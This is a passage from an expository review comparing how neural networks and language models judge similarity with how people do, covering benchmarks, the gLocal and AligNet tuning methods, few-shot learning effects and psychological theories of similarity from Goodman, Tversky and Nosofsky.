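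A researcher can test a language model on similarity by computing cosines between its word embeddings, as with an image network, or by asking the model which words are most alike. Only the first method measures the embedding space that a neighbor search would use.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, did both with 32 models. The task gave an anchor word and two others, and asked which was closer in meaning to the anchor. At least 17 people had judged each of the 2,539 triplets, and the score was the share on which the model matched the majority. Guessing would score 50 percent, and an average person matched the majority 82 percent of the time. The results for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model tuned to follow instructions, show how far the two methods can diverge:

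| Parameters | Embeddings (%) | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 80 | 44 |
| 1.5 billion | 78 | 57 |
| 3 billion | 79 | 70 |
| 7 billion | 79 | 79 |

The embeddings were close to the level of an average person at every model size, but the answers reached a similar level only in the largest model. A model with 270 million parameters never answered in the required format, yet its embeddings matched the majority 79 percent of the time. Small models evidently contain similarity information that doesn't appear in their answers.

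The embedding scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers report each model's best layer, chosen on the same triplets used for scoring. A model could also score higher than an average person, since one that always predicted the majority choice would score 100 percent. The embeddings were poor at showing which triplets people disagreed about. In the example that gave the paper its title, the anchor is "cat" and the options are "rat" and "meow". Most people chose "meow", but every model that hadn't been instruction-tuned chose "rat".

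The task affects how closely a language model's answers reflect its embeddings. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the two in eight models, using 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In one task the models made forced choices between words, and in the other, free association, they named words in response to a cue. The forced choices matched the similarities inside the models much better. A researcher who has access only to a model's answers can therefore learn something about its embeddings.

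Agreement on sentences is harder to establish. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly well with people's, but that RSA gave much lower correlations. GPT-4 was the most consistent. Llama's RSA correlation was 0.32 for idioms and close to zero for sarcasm.

### Pictures and words together

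For the *Aligned Machine* benchmark, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) recruited 115 people through social media. Each person made 25 judgments, for a total of 2,875, by looking at two pairs and choosing the more similar one. A pair could contain words, images or one of each. The researchers compared the choices with cosine similarities from 12 widely used embedding models, seven for text only and five for both text and images.

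| Comparison | Text-only models (%) | Text-and-image models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of words | 57–69 | Lowest of the three, some below 50 |
| Pairs of one word and one image | – | 51.5–56.1 |
| Two pairs of images | – | 58.5–63.5 |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the highest score, 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to put images and text in one space may make it less precise about words, which would explain why models such as CLIP did worst on words alone.

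The low scores on mixed pairs may be due more to the judgments than to the models. Exactly two people judged each of 161 comparisons, and they agreed only 52.8 percent of the time. Two people would agree about that often if 62 percent of people favored one pair in each comparison ($0.62^2+0.38^2\approx 0.53$). In that case, no predictor could match more than about 62 percent of individual choices.

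Most of those 161 comparisons were probably mixed, because the 917 mixed judgments were spread over 672 different comparisons. The models' 51.5 to 56.1 percent should therefore be compared with a ceiling of roughly 62 percent, not 100. People may have disagreed so much because the researchers paired the words at random, which often meant choosing between two unrelated pairs.

The benchmark has only 100 comparisons for words alone and 100 for images alone, so a single model's score on either has a margin of error of about ten points. The differences among the five text-and-image models are too small to rank them. The benchmark also covers only English, and only single words and pictures. Its results support the conclusion that current embeddings agree with people only partly, but they don't yet show which model is best.

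In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on grouping tasks drawn from earlier studies of human perception. For the 15 image networks, they derived answers from cosines or simple readouts of the embeddings. The other 30 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, took the image as input and generated answers as text.

On 500 THINGS triplets, CLIP scored highest among the image networks, at 49.8 percent. Ten of the 23 commercial models did better, with GPT-5.5 highest at 56.2 percent, though most of their leads over CLIP were within the margin of error. None of the seven open models that answered in words beat the 39 percent that a model would get by always naming the same position. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, scored 32.2 percent even though it processes images with a version of CLIP. As with the small language models, its answers didn't reflect the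 similarity information in the embedding.

The model that agreed most with people about objects didn't agree most about simpler features. When the task was to pick the odd color out of three, DINOv2, a self-supervised network, made the same choice as people 70 percent of the time, while CLIP did so only 51 percent of the time. Accuracy was again a poor guide to human-likeness. In a test of recognizing objects from their silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four shared errors with people as much as people shared errors with one another.

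According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues looked for human-like dimensions in odd-one-out answers about the THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model. SPoSE found 66 dimensions in each model's answers, many of them easy to interpret, and the resulting spaces strongly resembled the human one. More recently, in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues used the 66 human dimensions to train multimodal models, which then agreed better with people's similarity judgments. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had left out some of the human structure.

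### Does size still make no difference?

Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that making networks larger was unlikely to be enough. Their image-text networks were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but after a linear map they all scored within a point or two of each other. Later work supports this conclusion for embeddings. Among the 162 image networks, neither size nor performance explained which dimensions were widely shared. In the word task, embeddings from models with a few hundred million parameters did as well as those from models with several billion.

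Larger language models gave answers about similarity that were closer to people's in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, about the similarity of 128 THINGS concepts given as words. They used 35,000 answers from each model to place the concepts in a space, then measured how well it matched the human space after rotation and scaling. The correlation between model size and agreement was 0.45. Agreement also rose with scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, unlike in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of image networks.

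When the researchers accounted for other properties of the models, the number of parameters no longer helped predict agreement with people. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. But the width of a model's layers still mattered, and wider layers make a model larger, so the analysis doesn't show that size is irrelevant. It also can't establish causes, because the researchers compared existing models instead of training new ones that differed in only one respect.

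Among the most capable models, neither size nor general ability guarantees agreement with people. GPT-5.4 scored lower in this study than some open models with much weaker test results, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, did notably well. In Athreya and Malladi's object task, GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in its family, matched 54.6 percent of people's choices, while GPT-5.4 matched 39.2 percent. A language model must reach a certain size before its answers reflect the similarities it encodes. Above that size, and for embeddings at any size tested, the training method predicts agreement better than the number of parameters does.

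## Can a network be trained to agree with people, and what else changes?

Since the training method strongly affects agreement with people, an obvious step is to train on their judgments directly. The lightest methods adjust a network's finished embeddings without changing the network itself. The most ambitious, AligNet, retunes whole networks on ten million artificial judgments. Both approaches greatly improve agreement about different kinds of things, such as a lizard and a cucumber. Agreement about things of the same kind, such as two moths, improves less and sometimes gets worse.

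### Reweighting a finished embedding

The simplest adjustment is to change how much each number in the embedding counts, as in the example of the moths and their backgrounds. Peterson and colleagues did this in 2018 with the ratings they had collected. They left the network unchanged and fitted one weight, $w_k$, for each number in the embedding:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,x_k\,y_k$$

A linear map is more flexible because it can also combine the numbers. In 2020, Attarian, Roads and Mozer also transformed network embeddings to predict human similarity judgments, and two years later Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted linear maps to the THINGS choices. The map replaces each embedding $x$ with $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. The similarity $S'$ of two images is the dot product of their mapped embeddings. Fitting looks for the $W$ and $b$ that make this loss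 small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{choices}}\log\frac{e^{S'_{ab}}}{e^{S'_{ij}}+e^{S'_{ik}}+e^{S'_{jk}}}$$

Here $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three items in a triplet, $a$ and $b$ are the two that the person put together, and $n$ is the number of choices.

Suppose a network places a lizard close to a cucumber because both are green. Let the first number in each embedding stand for "green" and the second for "animal". The lizard is at (2, 1), the cucumber at (2, 0) and the dog at (0, 1). The dot products are 4 for lizard and cucumber, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for cucumber and dog. If a person picks the cucumber as the odd one out, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.047, so its loss is 3.07. A map that halves the first number and doubles the second moves the three items to (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The lizard's dot product is now 4 with the dog and 1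 with the cucumber. The person's choice gets a probability of 0.94, and the loss drops to 0.07.

The improvement carries over to new photos. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues fitted such a map for a version of CLIP in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) and tested it on THINGS objects they had held back. Odd-one-out accuracy rose by about 13 points, and the correlation with King's on-screen arrangements rose from 0.36 to 0.64.

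### How a better score can spoil the neighbors

The same kind of map destroyed most of the order among close neighbors. The researchers found the nearest neighbor of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos before and after applying the map, and only 12.2 percent of the photos kept the same one.

The THINGS choices never involve two moths, so preserving fine detail doesn't help the map predict them. To keep the map from fitting noise, the researchers also penalized the sum of its squared weights, which shrinks any weight that doesn't help predict the choices. The map could therefore multiply a number that records wing pattern by almost zero, putting two moths with different wings in nearly the same place.

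One remedy is to add a penalty that pulls $W$ toward a multiple of the identity matrix, the map that leaves every embedding unchanged. Wing pattern then keeps roughly its original weight unless the choices support changing it. With this penalty alone, 73.7 percent of the photos kept their nearest neighbor.

The researchers' gLocal (global-local) transform adds a further safeguard. For each photo, it converts the cosines with all the other photos into probabilities, with most of the probability going to the closest ones. It does this before and after the map, and penalizes differences between the two sets:

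$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log p'_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of photos, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that photo $i$ originally gave to photo $j$, and $p'_{ij}$ is the probability after the map. Suppose a moth originally gives 0.7 to one moth and 0.3 to another. If the map leaves these values alone, the moth's contribution to the sum is 0.61. If the map swaps them, the contribution rises to 0.95. The full objective balances both losses and keeps the pull toward the identity matrix $I$:

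$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}+\lambda\lVert W-\bar{w}I\rVert^2$$

The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by trying different values, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. With gLocal, 76.3 percent of the photos kept their nearest neighbor. The local loss adds less than three points to this figure, so most of the protection comes from pulling $W$ toward the identity.

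The next table shows results for one version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Five-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labeled examples per class. For anomaly detection, the system flags images that are far from their nearest neighbors among normal images, and the score is the chance that an abnormal image is farther from those neighbors than a normal image is from its own.

| Measure | Original | Map without safeguards | gLocal |
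|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS (%) | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Correlation with Cichy's arrangements | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Five-shot accuracy, average (%) | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| Anomaly detection, average (%) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The safeguards barely reduced agreement with people, and without them the map lowered five-shot accuracy by 20 points. gLocal helped most when the test images showed different members of a category from the training images, as when a classifier learns "dog" from Dalmatians and then must recognize poodles. In one anomaly test of this kind, the score rose from 73.7 to 87.1 percent. When the researchers fitted the map to deliberately wrong choices, it either changed nothing or made performance much worse, so the benefit seems to come from the human judgments.

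There were exceptions. Two versions of CLIP trained on a different image collection didn't improve on the most fine-grained sets. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved at learning broad categories from a few examples, but hardly at all on other tasks. The researchers suspect that these networks' embeddings lack the concepts people use, in which case no reweighting could recover them.

gLocal preserves the neighbors the network already had, whether or not people find them similar. This is its main strength, but it is also a limitation for neighbor-based explanations. If a moth's nearest neighbor looked odd before gLocal was applied, the search will usually return the same photo afterwards, even though the network's overall agreement with people has risen sharply.

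### AligNet's artificial judgments

Researchers have to tune a network's parameters to change what it computes rather than just how its output is weighted. The THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photos, which is too few for this. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore built AligNet, which uses one network's judgments in place of people's to train other networks. The group also tried tuning two networks directly on THINGS, as reported in the supplement to the 2024 preprint of the same title. Almost every setting made the networks worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example. The tuned networks also agreed with people less, even on THINGS, than the same networks did after AligNet training.

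The stand-in, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP, which learned from images and captions much as CLIP did. The researchers fitted a linear map to THINGS, with the pull toward the identity, but used probabilities instead of single choices. The probabilities came from VICE, which estimates how likely people are to choose each pair in a triplet. A triplet that divides people therefore has a different target from one on which everyone agrees. The map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, close to the noise ceiling of about 67 percent.

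The researchers then ran the 1.28 million ImageNet training photos through the teacher and sorted the embeddings into 500 clusters, without using the photos' labels. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photos from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher's similarities, with no human judgments of these triplets, to compute a probability for each of the three possible pairs.

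Finally, they tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a procedure known as distillation. The loss for a triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three pairs and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18. It is zero when the two match. The student learns which pair the teacher scored highest and how close each decision was. A second penalty keeps the student's parameters near their starting values.

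The researchers' sampling method never produces a triplet with three photos from one cluster. If all the moths fall into one cluster, the network gets no training on which of two moths is more like a third.

### Agreement at three levels

To find out where agreement improved, the researchers collected the Levels dataset. Its coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, its fine triplets show three things of one kind, and its class-boundary triplets show two of one kind and one of another. The researchers recruited 473 people online, who judged 330 triplets each. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the same odd one out as most people did. The table shows the scores before and after AligNet.

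| Network | Original training | Coarse (%) | Fine (%) | Class boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labels | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B (medium) | Labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L (large) | Labels | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP (medium) | Matching captions | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
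| DINOv1 | No labels | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| One person, compared with four others | – | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

In the journal article, coarse scores range from 36.09 to 57.38 percent before tuning and from 65.70 to 68.56 percent after it. The supplement's scores for ViT-L fall just outside both ranges. On average, the seven networks gained 23 points on coarse triplets but only 9 on fine ones. DINOv1, which had the best fine score before tuning, did not improve on fine triplets.

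Some of these gains did not come from human judgments. When the researchers distilled the original teacher, without the map fitted to THINGS, the students' average still rose by about 10 points on coarse triplets and 6 on fine ones. Human judgments therefore account for a little over half of the coarse gain but only about 3 points of the fine gain. Fitting a linear map to a network without retuning the network instead lowered the fine scores of five of the seven networks, including ViT-S, whose score fell from 51.3 to 43.4 percent.

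Gains were also uneven on Peterson's ratings within single categories. Agreement improved for animals and automobiles, but there was no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The researchers attribute this to animals and vehicles being more common in THINGS. They were surprised to see any fine-grained improvement, since the human data contain mostly coarse comparisons.

The researchers also showed two multimodal language models three photos at a time and asked which was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0 percent on coarse triplets and 58.8 percent on fine ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3 percent on both. The tuned networks did clearly better on coarse triplets. But Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven on fine triplets, although the article describes AligNet as ahead overall. Both Gemini models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about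 current models.

### Why a network can outscore people

Every tuned network scored higher on coarse triplets than the 61.92 percent for people, but the two scores measure different things. A network has to match the majority of five people. For the human score, the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority of the other four. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the networks are more human than people.

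Suppose three of the five people pick the first photo, one picks the second and one picks the third. A network that picks the first photo scores 100 percent on this triplet. The human score is 60 percent, because only three of the five people match the most popular answer among the other four. A network that always gave the most popular answer would behave unlike almost any individual, since people often disagree with the majority. The tuned networks are far from doing this, as they still miss the most popular answer on about a third of the coarse triplets.

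Response times provide a separate check, because the training data did not include them. People took longest on coarse triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three pairs. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. The tuned networks therefore tended to be less certain on the triplets that people found harder.

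### Gains and losses on other tasks

Before tuning, a label-trained network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their color, texture or background. After tuning, it placed lizards closer to other animals. This helps a classifier learning "animal" from a single photo of a lizard, because other animals are now the closest matches.

With one example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It multiplied DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds by 2.7. Accuracy also rose on tests with unfamiliar members of known categories, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that networks tend to misclassify.

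According to the supplement, most of the improvement in learning from a few examples came from the teacher and the distillation method. Students of a teacher trained without human judgments did almost as well, though the human judgments added a small, fairly consistent benefit. AligNet also made SigLIP slightly less accurate on corrupted photos and on drawings and sculptures, and the newer SigLIP2 gained little or lost accuracy on unusual images. On BAPPS, the set of distorted patches used for LPIPS, agreement with people changed by less than two points on every part of the test.

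In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tuned networks on NIGHTS, the dataset of human similarity judgments behind DreamSim. Tuning improved results in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, probably because many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects. It also improved results in 27 of 36 comparisons on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on dividing an image into regions. Performance mostly held up on specialized images, such as medical scans, but fell on some tasks with natural photos where the networks had already been strong. Overall, tuning on NIGHTS helped more than tuning on the small distortions in BAPPS or the broad comparisons in THINGS.

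In one experiment, the researchers found the three labeled images nearest to a new one and gave them to OpenFlamingo, a model that processes both images and text, before it classified the new image. Neighbors from the tuned networks led to more accurate answers across a wide range of image types. These neighbors were therefore more informative for OpenFlamingo, but a person may not use examples the same way.

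Researchers can train a network to agree with people before its ordinary training instead of after it. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes training CLIP's image encoder on NIGHTS first.

### Why very low agreement might also help

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) predicted a U-shaped relationship between a network's agreement with people and its ability to learn from a few examples. Networks with very high or very low agreement should learn well, and those in between should learn badly.

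Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is closer to the cat than to the truck. The student tries to place the object in its own space, where the correct answer is the opposite of the teacher's with probability $\varepsilon$. The amount of usable information in each answer, in bits, is

$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

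If teacher and student agree on 90 percent of questions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $C$ is about 0.53, so the student needs roughly 1.9 answers for each bit. If they agree on 60 percent, it needs about 34. At 50 percent, the answers carry no information. Below that, they become informative again, because a student that disagrees with the teacher on 90 percent of questions can reverse every answer.

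Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image networks, using Peterson's ratings to measure agreement with people. Accuracy after learning from a few examples followed a U shape as agreement increased, and distance from the average level of agreement explained about 20 percent of the variation in one-shot accuracy. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-A, where the five networks that correlated most with people's ratings averaged 59.9 percent accuracy, the five closest to the mean correlation averaged 10.3 percent, and the five with the lowest correlations averaged 30.9 percent.

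These results support the U shape more than the explanation for it. In the theory, the lowest point is at 50 percent agreement, but the test centered the U on the average of the 491 networks. Even the network with the lowest agreement could match people on more than half of the questions, in which case there would be nothing to reverse. The design of particular networks may also matter, since all the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low agreement and learned well from a few examples.

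The study also compared different networks, so it can't show what happens when researchers raise one network's agreement with people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that a partial increase could hurt by moving a network into the middle of the range. AligNet's label-trained networks started with low agreement and mostly improved, but tuning moved them all the way to high agreement. The relationship also weakened as images became less like the ones people rated, from everyday objects to clothing to handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect physical laws to be a better guide than human similarity judgments in fields such as protein folding.

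### From accuracy to explanations

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AligNet as "a step towards building more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Greater accuracy on unfamiliar photos is a good reason to trust a network more in general, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. None of these experiments had people judge a decision from the neighbors displayed with it.

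The closest experiment compared AligNet with the version that used no human judgments. In it, 49 people rated the similarity of photos in 200 pairs, chosen because the two models' similarities differed most on them. Both photos in a pair came from the same ImageNet category. People's similarity ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with the other version's. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together.

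This is encouraging because the comparisons stay within categories, as those in a neighbor display usually do. But the researchers told people to judge meaning and ignore superficial visual features. AligNet placed photos of the same thing close together even when they differed in color or style, which fits that instruction. Someone comparing a moth with its neighbor by eye needs the two to look alike, and a network that gives less weight to appearance could choose worse neighbors for that purpose.

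Researchers have also begun to test whether networks that agree more with people have features that people can understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that a model's interpretability to people correlated strongly with its agreement on coarse similarity, but not significantly with its agreement on fine similarity. The reported p-values imply that the fine comparisons covered only six models, so they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

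Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, measured interpretability by showing people what a feature responds to and asking them to predict where it would respond in a new image. Self-supervised networks were consistently less interpretable than label-trained ones. If interpretability simply rose with coarse agreement, we would expect the opposite, because the label-trained networks in the AligNet study had the lowest coarse scores before tuning. However, the two studies may have used different networks, and understanding a single feature is a different task from judging whether a neighbor supports a decision.

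## Is there a single human similarity to agree with?

A score for human agreement depends partly on what people took "similar" to mean. AligNet's raters judged how close photos were in meaning. If they had been asked how much the photos looked alike, they would probably have given different ratings, and AligNet's agreement with them might have been lower. The THINGS instructions gave no criterion, so each participant had to decide what made an object the odd one out.

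### Similar in what respect?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect they are similar. He compared similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference, and called it "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) illustrate the argument with Mary, who says that John is similar to Bill. We don't know what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players, which makes the word "similar" redundant.

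Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem, because any two things share infinitely many. A moth and a garbage truck are both lighter than the Moon and less than a light-year from Paris. Unless something limits which properties count, we can't show that a moth is more like a butterfly than like a truck.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible, but argue that it changes systematically and that the process of comparing two things largely determines which of their properties people consider. They cite a 1982 experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context was pets. Answers also change with age: a five-year-old says that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later.

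In one of their experiments, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape with three clear prongs and a bump that could be a fourth. Students saw this shape paired with one that clearly had either three or four prongs, and they tended to describe it as having the same number as its partner. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions matched the partner and 4.86 contradicted it. The bias also appeared when students listed differences (7.20 against 4.76).

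This may matter for neighbor-based explanations, because the neighbor could change what people see in the new photo. If a moth has a smudge that might be an eyespot, a neighbor with a clear eyespot could lead people to see the smudge as one too. The experiment used simple line drawings, so extending the result to photos is a guess.

Medin and colleagues also defend judgments of overall similarity. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has good reason to be careful, even without knowing which features go with venom, because things that are alike in many ways often share other properties that nobody has checked. This is the best argument for showing people a neighbor chosen by overall similarity, and it is strongest when nobody knows which feature matters.

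### Direction and context

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) showed that people's similarity judgments often depend on the direction of the comparison, unlike the distance between two points. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. Errors in recognizing letters were also asymmetric. When people saw two letters very briefly, they mistook a letter for one that contained it, as E contains F, 17.1 percent of the time, and made the reverse mistake 12.4 percent of the time.

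Tversky explained the asymmetry by treating each item as a set of features rather than a point:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out, and in the simplest case it counts them. When we ask how similar $a$ is to $b$, we focus on $a$, so the features that only $a$ has get more weight and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

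Suppose the two items share 3 features, 1 belongs only to $a$ and 4 belong only to $b$. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2:

$$s(a,b)=3-0.8\cdot 1-0.2\cdot 4=1.4 \qquad s(b,a)=3-0.8\cdot 4-0.2\cdot 1=-0.4$$

People judge a less distinctive item to be more similar to a more distinctive one than the other way around, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

A neighbor display always compares the new photo with training photos, so the direction of comparison never changes, but the unequal weights can still change which neighbor comes first. Suppose the new photo $a$ has 4 features, the training photo $b$ has 7, and a second training photo $c$ has only 2, both shared with $a$. The formula gives $s(a,c)=2-0.8\cdot 2=0.4$, which is lower than the score for $b$, so $b$ is the better match. If each photo is instead a list of ones and zeros for the features it has or lacks, the cosine is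 0.57 for $b$ and 0.71 for $c$, so a search would return $c$. The weights in this example are invented, and Tversky's ratings are better evidence for the direction of the asymmetry than for its size.

The wording of the question also matters. In another of Tversky's experiments, 67 percent of one group said that West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70 percent of a second group said that the two Germanys were more *different*. Tversky's explanation is that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinctive features when judging difference, and the two Germanys, as the well-known pair, have many of both. Asking for the odd one out could therefore produce different data from asking which two items are most alike.

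The most famous of Tversky's results concerns the other options on the list. Students chose the country most similar to Austria from three options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people first sort the countries into groups, then give more weight to the features that define the groups. With Poland on the list, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list, the natural division was geographic, which put Austria with Hungary.

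Much of the change has a simpler explanation. Norway is so much like Sweden that it could take Sweden's votes without making Sweden seem any less like Austria. Sweden and Norway together received 40 percent, only nine points below Sweden's share of the first vote. Each group had 35 students, so the remaining difference is about three people.

Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated the research in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* and again found an effect on choices, averaging 4.75 percent. When people ranked the options, which prevents one option from taking another's votes, the effect was 0.41 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The other options clearly influence which item people choose, but it is less certain that they change how similar two items seem.

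### Adjusting the space to the context

Defenders of spatial models don't have to give up distances to explain context. Robert Nosofsky's answer, from 1986, was that attention stretches some dimensions of the space and shrinks others:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_k-y_k)^2}$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and depend on the task. Suppose the first dimension is a butterfly's color and the second is its spots. A new butterfly is at (1, 1). One training photo, at (1, 4), has the same color, and another, at (3, 1), has the same spots. With equal weights, the distances are 2.12 and 1.41, so the one with matching spots is nearer. If color gets a weight of 0.9 and spots 0.1, the distances become 0.95 and 1.90, and the one with the matching color is nearer.

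In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky estimated the positions of 16 simple items from how often people confused them. The same positions then accurately predicted how people sorted the items in four different categorization tasks, as long as the attention weights could change from task to task. One space can therefore serve several purposes if the distances within it can change with the task. Changing the weights alone doesn't explain the asymmetry between North Korea and China, because the distance is still equal in both directions unless the weights also depend on which item comes first.

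The linear maps fitted to THINGS reweight an embedding once, for every purpose. Born and colleagues instead compute a new reweighting for each context. They used the ImageNet-HSJ answers, with the query photo as the context for judging the others. A shared linear map first adjusts every photo's embedding and scales it to length 1, giving $\tilde x$. A small network then uses the context photo's embedding to produce a matrix, $B_c$, that converts the 768 numbers in $\tilde x$ into 16 or 32. The similarity of two photos is the dot product of these shorter lists:

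$$s_{ij|c}=(B_c\tilde x_i)\cdot(B_c\tilde x_j)=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j \qquad A_c=B_c^{\top}B_c$$

In one example, the context is a deer and the triplet is a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. If the first number in each embedding stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle", the dog could be at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart, which includes a horse, at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer produces a matrix that doubles the first number in each embedding and halves the second, the cart's similarity becomes 2.4 to the dog and 0.2 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. On the real photos, the version without context also picked the dog, while the version with context picked the canoe, as the participant did.

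The next table gives odd-one-out accuracy on test triplets, for three networks and their AligNet versions.

| Network | Unadjusted (%) | One map for all contexts (%) | Context-dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

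The gain of up to 15 percent that Born and colleagues report from context is relative. For the AligNet version of SigLIP, context raises the score from 59.5 to 68.5, which is 9 percentage points, or about 15 percent of 59.5. Context adds roughly 7 to 10 points across the six networks, while a better fixed map adds less than 3 for the AligNet versions.

This gain is hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the triplets. The odd one out is always the photo the participant passed over, so a model could do well by rejecting the photo least like the query, without changing how similar the other photos are to each other. The method allows this shortcut because if $B_c$ has a single useful row, equal to an embedding $c$ of the query, the similarity of two photos becomes $(c\cdot\tilde x_i)(c\cdot\tilde x_j)$. As long as these dot products are positive, the two photos closest to the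 query get the highest score.

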